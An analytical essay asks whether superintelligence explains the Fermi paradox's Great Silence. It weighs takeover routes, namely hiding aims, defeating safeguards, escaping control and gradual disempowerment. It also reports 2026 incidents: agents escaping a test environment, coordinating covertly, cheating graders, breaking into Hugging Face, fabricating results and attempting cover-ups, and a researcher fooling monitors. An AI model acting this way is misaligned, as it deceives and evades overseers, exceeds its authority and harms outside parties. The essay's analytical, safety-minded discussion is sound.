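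The hard-steps model offers a positive reason to think that intelligence is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983 after noticing that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection, so it would be odd if they were similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets run out of time and observers find themselves on the few where evolution was quick enough. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes a step as hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time".

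The model also predicts when success should come. If evolution needs k hard steps, the chance of completing them by time t grows as t to the power k. On the planets that succeed, the last step comes on average after k/(k + 1) of the time available, which is halfway through for one step and five-sixths of the way through for five. Carter at first favoured one or two steps. Later research suggested that the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, which would mean that about 82 per cent of its habitable period has passed. That fits four or five steps better. We cannot infer from this timing how hard the steps are, because it is almost the same on successful planets whether the steps would take 100 billion years on average or 100 trillion. The model therefore does not give a value for n.

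In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues challenged the reasoning. They examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. People regard these steps as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but the paper gave other possible explanations. Earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving fossils. The first organisms to succeed may also have taken up the available space and resources, or changed the environment so much that nothing similar could start again. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

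They also explained why humans appeared so late. People need at least about 53 per cent of the present level of oxygen, and the Earth has reliably had that much only for roughly the last 400 million years, about 9 per cent of its history. On this view, the timing of evolution depended on changes in the environment, and each step may have been likely once conditions allowed it.

Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the model. Its defenders can argue that if a planet's air seldom fills with oxygen in time, the hard step has only moved from biology to geology. Other researchers are still looking for unlikely steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which discusses the reassessment, concentrates on the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to Carter's original two candidates, the genetic code and the last advance in the development of the brain.

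The outcome of this debate affects the ASI claim in two opposing ways. If there are no hard steps, civilisations may be common, and anyone who expects them to expand visibly has more need of a late filter to explain why we see none. But n is then larger, so a larger share of civilisations has to fail. Mills and colleagues do not conclude that a late filter exists, and they note that most researchers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence are not puzzled by the lack of detections, because they have searched so little.

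Astronomers may be able to test the alternatives by studying the air of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare. If the hard step is photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen, many planets should have air like that of the early Earth, with very little oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should both be common on older planets. If astronomers found many oxygen-rich planets but no signs of technology, the likely obstacle would be the evolution of intelligence or something that happens after it.

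## Judging the ways superintelligence could end a civilisation

The calculations so far represent failure as a number and leave out its causes. ASI, or the race to build it, could end a civilisation in three main ways. AI could make a war or an epidemic far worse before anyone has built ASI. An ASI could take over because its goals differ from those of its makers. Or people could gradually lose control of their institutions as machines do more of the work of running them.

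Each route requires a series of steps and fails if any one of them fails. The last step, leaving no survivors, matters most for the Great Filter, because a disaster that some survive may only delay a civilisation's expansion. We can learn from the evidence how hard humans are to wipe out, but very little about any other species.

### War and disease before superintelligence

The war route has four steps:

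1. Rival powers give AI a part in their weapons or their military decisions.
2. In a crisis, the AI's speed or its errors push them into a major war.
3. The war becomes nuclear.
4. Nobody survives, or the survivors never rebuild.

Garrett thinks such a war could destroy the machines along with their makers. This helps his explanation, since no successor AI would be left for astronomers to find.

The second step is doubtful. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight adds a further safeguard. Other species might lack these restraints, but the claim holds only if nearly all of them do.

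The fourth step is weaker still. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate, but did not consider whether it would try.

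Vermeer's team found that nuclear war did not meet their test, because they expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Humans are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

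Disease is more dangerous, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. Reaching everyone would be difficult, because isolated communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

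They also concluded that extinction was plausible in their scenarios only if somebody intended it. Before ASI exists, that has to be a human. A group that wanted to kill everyone would have to keep hunting for survivors while its own members were dying and the society that supplied it was falling apart. A war or an epidemic made worse by AI would therefore most likely cause civilisation to collapse but leave survivors.

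*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for less confidence. Disasters could happen together. For instance, someone could release a pathogen and then fire nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived it. A small population that had lost most of its technology would also be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe must kill virtually everyone across all the environments in which humans live, leave the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, and overwhelm people's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

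#### Why collapse changes so little

Bostrom points out that a few thousand years of recovery hardly matter on the timescale of the Galaxy, so a civilisation that collapses and recovers can still expand later. Suppose that 100 civilisations reach humanity's stage. Ten die out, one expands visibly, and the other 89 collapse and recover. Those 89 then face the same odds again, as do any that collapse a second time. Eventually there are ten extinctions for every expansion, so one civilisation in 11 expands.

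The number of collapses has dropped out of the calculation. If s is the chance of success at each attempt and e is the chance of extinction, then:

share that eventually succeeds = s/(s + e)

For only one civilisation in 72 million to succeed, extinction must be about 72 million times as likely as success at each attempt, no matter how common collapse is.

The formula assumes that a species can keep trying. A planet that will stay habitable for another billion years has time for 100,000 attempts of 10,000 years each, so time is unlikely to run out. A collapse that made recovery impossible, perhaps because the first attempt had used up the easily reached fuels and metals, would count as an extinction. Anyone who argues that war is the filter has to show that nearly every war would make recovery impossible.

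### Takeover by a superintelligence

An ASI could remove the two main limits on the first route. It could supply the intention to kill everyone, and it might still be working when human society had collapsed. The steps are:

1. The makers build an ASI whose goals conflict with their survival.
2. It escapes their control, either by hiding its aims or by defeating their safeguards.
3. It gains control of enough machinery, energy and weapons to overpower them.
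4. It becomes able to run and repair itself without them.
5. It kills them, or prevents them from ever regaining control.

These steps closely match the four things Vermeer's team thought an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. If it lacked any one, the attempt would fail. They added that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

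Of the team's scenarios, a heated climate came closest to disproving their hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise production of the gases on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitoring.

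#### Dependence on people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make the fullest sceptical case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. They accept that a superintelligent AI could cause extinction but consider it very unlikely.

Richards and colleagues first reject the popular argument that intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones, which the history of life does not support. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, including many that were surely more intelligent than plants. One species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment it depends on. Richards and colleagues argue that AI does none of these things. It does not compete with us for resources,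 because we supply its energy, chips and networks.

An AI that killed us would therefore destroy what keeps it running. To survive, it would first need to fully automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and every supply chain between them. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, because robots are improving much more slowly than software. They expect a superintelligence to understand that it needs people until automation is complete, and to preserve them until then. Each stage of automation would also give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

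The RAND team's argument relied on the same dependence. They wrote that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently needs "would almost certainly shut down". An ASI that attacked too early would therefore probably stop working, whether or not anyone survived.

This is a good argument about the near future, but it is weaker as an objection to the cosmic claim, because dependence on people would only delay an ASI. Richards and colleagues concede that once everything was automated, an ASI might decide people were superfluous. A delay of a century or two makes no difference to the Great Silence unless the civilisation uses the time to learn to control its machines or to settle other worlds. The expectation of lasting cooperation has the same weakness, since an ASI would lose its reason to preserve people once it no longer needed them.

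*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that loss of control is the decisive event. An AI that held power permanently could take as long as it needed, so it would not have to reach every island and bunker in a single attack. It could also make some people kill others, as governments have done in past genocides.

RAND's test is also stricter than the Great Filter claim requires, because Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human. A population that survived under permanent machine rule would not count as extinct, but it would never build a visible civilisation of its own. The destruction version of the claim could therefore allow survivors, provided that they never regained control and the machines ruling them remained invisible.

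#### The weakest step

The first step looks like the weakest. An AI's goals depend on how its makers build and train it, and nobody has shown that almost every method, used by almost every species, produces goals that are fatal to the makers. Garrett's reason, that the makers take up energy and space, could apply to any species. He also thinks a civilisation could not save itself by merging with its machines, for instance through brain-computer implants, because an AI would gain little from a body that ages, thinks slowly and needs constant care.

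A broader version of his reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. If this is true of all minds, it could be a shared cause that makes a very high failure rate believable. But it would have to apply even to AI systems designed to accept limits. A machine that keeps acquiring energy is also unlikely to be invisible.

The number of steps adds to the difficulty. If each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it, takeover succeeds in 59 per cent of civilisations. For takeover alone to leave only one in 72 million civilisations surviving, each step could fail in only about three civilisations in a billion.

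### Gradual loss of control

The third route is a gradual loss of human power through ordinary competition. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and no machine ever tried to seize control.

They start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. People exert control visibly through voting and consumer choice, and less visibly because these systems depend on them. In the United States, wages and other payments for work make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Companies have to pay people because they need workers, and have to please them because workers have money to spend. Governments rely on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to keep them fairly content.

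AI could end this dependence. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work.
2. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that hand decisions to machines.
3. Institutions stop needing people, and so lose their main reason to serve them.
4. People lose the power to reverse the change.
5. They can no longer obtain what they need to live, and die out.

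Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might fail to stop the process. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to listen to its citizens. People who expected machines to take their jobs would stop learning the skills those jobs require, which would make the machines more necessary. Culture might also change, because machines could keep alive ideologies that would usually have died out with the followers they destroyed.

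These pressures might be common in the universe, because they require only competing groups and a technology that gives the greatest advantage to whoever relies on it most. This makes gradual loss of control a better candidate for a shared cause than any particular political mistake. It also doesn't require intent, just as the Devonian plants had no objective. The RAND team's conclusion that extinction requires intent applied only to the three scenarios they studied.

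The fifth step is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps through state payments or company shares, while machines make a growing share of decisions. The economy grows and life may improve. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that feed them. Only absolute disempowerment leads towards extinction. Kulveit and colleagues call extinction plausible but don't estimate how likely it is.

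The difference between these two outcomes is whether people keep a share of the wealth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar chain, from capable AI to its widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to survive. According to this analysis, much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Since machines could produce food and shelter cheaply, even a small share of the economy might be enough. People might fail to secure that share, but nearly every species would have to fail for this to be the Great Filter.

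*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that such scenarios also assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs a defence, because the companies that build AI depend on a functioning society until automation is complete. If that society broke down before then, AI progress might stop with it and people would regain some influence.

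If the process ran to completion, recovery would be unlikely. Cruel governments in the past still needed people, and they eventually collapsed if they could not feed them. A fully automated economy could keep running while its people starved. But it would also leave behind a large and growing industrial system, which should be detectable from far away. Of the three routes, this one is therefore the best explanation for how a species fails, but the worst for why we see no sign of other civilisations.

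### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently these routes were almost entirely theoretical. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI systems. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation.

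The company let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had used an unapproved message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents had been working together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which had no solution. The attack was part of their research into how to trick the automated system that marked their answers. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

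The agents therefore had a narrow motive. They broke rules and harmed an outside company to pass a test. But Vermeer's four requirements provide a way to compare the incident with an attempt at extinction.

| What extinction would require | What the agents did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An aim to cause extinction | Attacked others in order to cheat on tests | Any reported aim of killing or ruling people |
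| Control of key physical systems | Broke into several computer systems | Control of factories, weapons or power supplies |
| Deceiving people and avoiding detection | Tried to keep their plans secret | Lasting concealment, since OpenAI found out |
| Surviving without people | Nothing relevant | Their own power, hardware and means of repair |

The incident was most worrying as a failure of containment. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents hacked through other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody noticed. They also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. An AI company had failed to keep its own systems inside a test, which makes the second step of the takeover route easier to believe.

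OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack, and the researchers had six days on the premises. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI models to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in that model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave her personal opinion in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. She also wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far AI behaviour had moved towards a takeover, not the probability of one. Even a complete takeover would be some distance from extinction.

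#### Motive, capability and containment across companies

METR had already looked for this kind of behaviour elsewhere, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its researchers access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very robust. It expected this to change substantially within months.

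The report included 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists escapes from test environments, invented results and attempted cover-ups. The agents were usually trying to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary published before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, adds that METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

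METR found that AI agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, when success was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's behaviour, which are the skills a takeover would need most, at least while people could still fight back.

METR also tested containment at Anthropic. One of its researchers worked inside the company for several weeks, playing the part of an AI trying to evade the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the company had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it can with a model's written reasoning, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

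METR had earlier concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents went undetected when nobody was looking for them, so it contradicts METR's finding less directly than it might seem to. Still, the incident shows that being able to stop misbehaving agents is of little use to a company that does not know about them.

We can't infer from any of this what ASI would want. METR has called for independent investigations into how the agents' motives arose from their training and the conditions in which they worked. The cause of the cheating also matters for the Fermi paradox. If it came from particular training methods, other developers could avoid it, and other civilisations might never have had the problem. If any system that learns from rewards tends to pursue them against its makers' wishes, the problem could be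 far more widespread.

### Experts' estimates and the silence

People who work on AI often call their estimate of the danger p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that there is no scientific way to determine this number. The term also has no fixed meaning, because some people count only human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. As the first route showed, these outcomes have very different implications for the Great Filter, so an estimate is of little use here without the exact question it answers.

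Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent. These predictions are judgements rather than measurements, and his team doubted that they were useful for policy. But even 10 per cent is far below the risk that civilisations would have to face for superintelligence to be the Great Filter.

A 10 per cent chance of extinction would be an appalling risk, but it would not explain the silence. Even if there had been only ten civilisations, the chance that all of them failed independently would be one in ten billion. The most common mistake in judging this premise is to treat evidence that ASI is dangerous, such as the break-in at Hugging Face or a worried expert's p(doom), as evidence that it is almost always fatal.

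The 10 per cent could describe our uncertainty rather than a failure rate, as in the earlier example of a shared cause. But if ASI destroys virtually every civilisation, it will almost certainly destroy humanity too. A person who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed by ASI therefore cannot consistently give a higher chance to the claim that ASI destroys virtually every civilisation, unless they think humanity is exceptional.

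The ceiling could be higher, because the forecasts cover only extinction and stop at 2100. Permanent rule by machines would also end a civilisation's prospects. If a 10 per cent risk recurred every 75 years, it would accumulate as in Sotos's model, and only one civilisation in 72 million would be left after about 13,000 years, but a forecast for this century gives no reason to expect the risk to recur.

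The best case for the destruction version combines the routes. A civilisation has to survive AI-assisted war, then the arrival of ASI, and then a slow loss of control. If the three dangers were independent and equally deadly, each would have to destroy 99.8 per cent of the civilisations that reached it, sparing about one in 416, for only one in 72 million to survive all three. That rate is far less extreme than a single filter would need, but still far above any estimate here. The dangers are also unlikely to be independent. A species cautious and cooperative enough to avoid a war over AI would probably be better than average at avoiding the other two dangers, so each later danger would destroy a smaller share of the civilisations that reached it.

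## Judging whether every civilisation would meet superintelligence before it spreads

An ASI can end a whole civilisation only if it can reach all of it. The claim therefore holds only if nearly every civilisation builds an ASI before settling other worlds. Garrett expects this because AI on Earth is advancing far faster than space settlement, and he thinks the same disparity will appear "across all emerging technical civilizations". There is good evidence for the disparity on Earth, but very little that other civilisations would share it.

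### The pace of AI on Earth

METR tracks AI progress using time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert an hour.

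From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and since then it has doubled about every four months. In January 2026, when the best model on METR's tasks had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already seemed much too low.

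These figures are imprecise. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

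A computer can also mark most of the tasks, which is not true of much real work. METR released new measurements in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong, at the research organisation Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

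*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. Naam found that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish the same job up to ten times faster.

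AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its main estimate, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

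Many researchers expect the quickest route to ASI to be recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each model helps to build a better one, faster each time. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set its threshold at AI letting it make two years of progress in one, and that the company said in August it had not reached that point. METR's estimate for October is roughly at that threshold.

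Forecasts differ by decades. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (2026) set March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to outperform nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical job in 2050, assuming this happens at all this century. AI with that ability would still fall short of ASI.

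For the order of events, a difference of 20 or 30 years matters only if humanity could settle another world in that time.

### How far humanity has spread

Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. In April 2026 the crew of Artemis II flew around it on a ten-day mission. NASA (2026) plans to send four astronauts into Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027 to practise docking with test versions of two lunar landers. According to UNN's *NASA has revealed the Artemis III plan*, preparations were about 90 days behind schedule by late October. NASA hopes to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028.

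SpaceX's lander uses almost all of its propellant to reach Earth orbit, so it has to refuel there before it can go on to the Moon. *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* (Dinner, 2026) lists the refuelling test and uncrewed landings among the steps still ahead for the companies building the landers. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, China aims to land astronauts by 2030, and NASA intends to build a base for long stays in the 2030s.

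A base that depends on deliveries from Earth would not protect anyone for long after they stopped. A self-sustaining colony would need to produce its own air, water, food and power, and to make spare parts for the machines that produce them, including computer chips. It would also need enough people to do this work and raise another generation. Vermeer's estimate that a few thousand survivors could revive the species applies to a planet with breathable air and open farmland. On Mars, the same number of people would also have to run the equivalent of a modern industrial economy.

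They could manage this only with a great deal of automation. A small colony would need much the same automated mines, power stations and chip factories as an ASI that had to survive without people. Garrett says AI is likely to be a key tool in becoming a multiplanetary species. This need for automation is a better reason to expect ASI first than the current state of NASA's programme, because it might apply to any species. But automation on this scale may not require superintelligence, and a colony of millions could rely more on human labour.

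Garrett thinks a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades, possibly centuries. Humans will therefore probably build ASI first, even if the slower forecasts are right. The main exception would be a very long stall in AI progress.

### What a single unfinished case can show

Earth is only one example, so even if AI is ahead of space settlement here, it is a common mistake to conclude that it must be ahead in nearly every civilisation.

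Suppose someone has no idea what share of civilisations build ASI before they settle other worlds, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If humanity then builds ASI first, this person's average estimate should rise from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, but the chance that the share exceeds 99.9 per cent rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. To become 95 per cent confident that the share is that high, the person would need to see about 3,000 randomly chosen civilisations all build ASI first.

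Humanity has neither built ASI nor founded a colony that could survive alone, so even our own case does not yet show which comes first. So far it shows only that a species can develop powerful AI while hardly leaving its planet.

A single success could do much more to refute the claim. If fewer than one in 72 million civilisations gets past ASI and expands, humanity is very unlikely to be one of them. Seeing humanity succeed would therefore be strong evidence that success is more common.

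One example can sometimes support a general conclusion. A chemist who measures the boiling point of pure water at a given pressure does not need to repeat the experiment on other planets, because the result would be the same. Garrett's extrapolation would be reasonable if something equally general, rather than human history, determined whether ASI comes before settlement.

### Reasons to expect the same order elsewhere

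The best candidate for a general cause is the nature of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any calculation, given the right instructions and enough memory and time. Modern computers come close to this, so a species that builds them to keep accounts or predict the weather also has machines that can run AI.

Intelligence is also useful for almost any purpose. A species that wanted better medicine, larger harvests or faster spacecraft would have a reason to build machines that could help achieve them. Settling another planet has a much narrower appeal, and the benefits may not arrive for generations.

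Evolution produces organisms that compete for resources, so rival groups are likely to exist on other planets. If AI gives one group an advantage, the others have to adopt it or fall behind. Garrett adds that AI is mostly a problem of information and computing, whereas space travel is limited by energy and materials. A program can be copied in seconds, while every tonne of a colony's equipment has to be lifted out of a planet's gravity.

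These arguments make it plausible that many technical civilisations develop AI, but they give weaker support to the idea that nearly all of them reach ASI before they settle elsewhere. AI has its own physical limits, since it needs advanced chips and large amounts of electricity. A species that had formed a single government before it invented computers would also not face the same competition.

### Reasons to expect exceptions

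Differences between civilisations in biology, energy, institutions and values matter here only if they affect AI development and space settlement unequally. The examples in the table are guesses about how this could happen.

| Difference from Earth | Effect on ASI | Effect on settlement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coal or oil | Delay | Delay | Same order, but later |
| Much stronger gravity | Little | Much harder | ASI first |
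| A second habitable planet nearby | Little | Much easier | Settlement could come first |
| A stable world government that bans advanced AI | Long delay | Little | Settlement could come first |
| Very long-lived individuals who avoid risk | Delay | Delay, though long journeys are easier | Unclear |
| Intelligent life in an ocean beneath ice, without fire | May never happen | May never happen | Silence without ASI |

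The ocean species would not expand, but ASI would not be the reason.

A calculation shows how much civilisations can vary before the claim fails. Suppose that a civilisation typically builds ASI 100 years after its first radio transmissions and establishes a self-sustaining settlement on another world after 300. Suppose also that, for each milestone, about two-thirds of civilisations take between half and twice the typical time, and that the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the two times vary independently, about 13 per cent of civilisations settle other worlds before they build ASI. For that share to fall to one in 72 million, settlement would typically have to take about 23,000 years, or 230 times as long as ASI.

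The times a civilisation takes to reach superintelligence and to settle other worlds are unlikely to be independent, because a rich or inventive civilisation would probably make faster progress on both. With a correlation of 0.9, settlement would need to take only about six times as long as superintelligence. Garrett's pattern could hold almost everywhere if how fast both technologies developed depended very closely on the same conditions. Nobody knows the correlation, and even if it were high, a few civilisations with unusual governments or a convenient neighbouring planet could break the pattern.

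Not every civilisation that settles first will expand visibly. If only one in a hundred does, the ratio in the independent case falls from about 230 to about 100, which is still very large.

### Restraint in 2026

A civilisation could also deliberately hold back AI until it had settled elsewhere. Events in 2026 suggest that people can hold AI back for a short time.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it announced a broader pause (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it had permission to do (*OpenAI shelves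 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Some rivals also talked about slowing down together. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination within the industry and between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to control the pace. By December, Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

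Restraint proved fragile the same year. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If every company adopted that policy, none of those in a close race would pause, even with inadequate safeguards.

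Governments did not remove this pressure. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He and six technology companies signed a safety accord in September, but it was voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models while discussing a slowdown, as Engadget reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*.

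According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. This was about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

A delay of weeks would not change whether ASI or settlement comes first. Humanity would have to hold back for decades or centuries, and events in 2026 give little reason to expect that. But for ASI to be the Great Filter, long-term restraint must fail almost everywhere, including among species with a single government, a stronger taboo or a more frightening early accident. If one civilisation in 10,000 held back long enough, 5,000 of Garrett's 50 million would reach other worlds without having built ASI.

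### Other planets as a refuge

Garrett proposes other planets as a refuge from ASI and expects the survivors of a disaster on one planet to learn from it. He also suggests using remote outposts to test AI without endangering everyone.

Distance is a good defence against the dangers that come before ASI. A virus cannot cross space by itself, and an infected crew would probably fall ill during the voyage of several months to Mars. Missiles would also take months, giving the colony time to see them coming.

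An ASI that could travel could also threaten colonies on other planets, and it might not need a spacecraft to reach them. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a colony that accepted software from Earth might install a copy of the ASI by mistake. Someone in a colony could also build an ASI there.

Whether settling more planets protects a civilisation depends on whether a fatal ASI can spread between them. Suppose that each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of producing such an ASI, and that a civilisation has settled five. If each ASI can destroy only its own planet, the chance that all five are lost in a century is one in 100,000. If any ASI can reach all of them, the chance is about 41 per cent, roughly four times the risk of staying on one planet.

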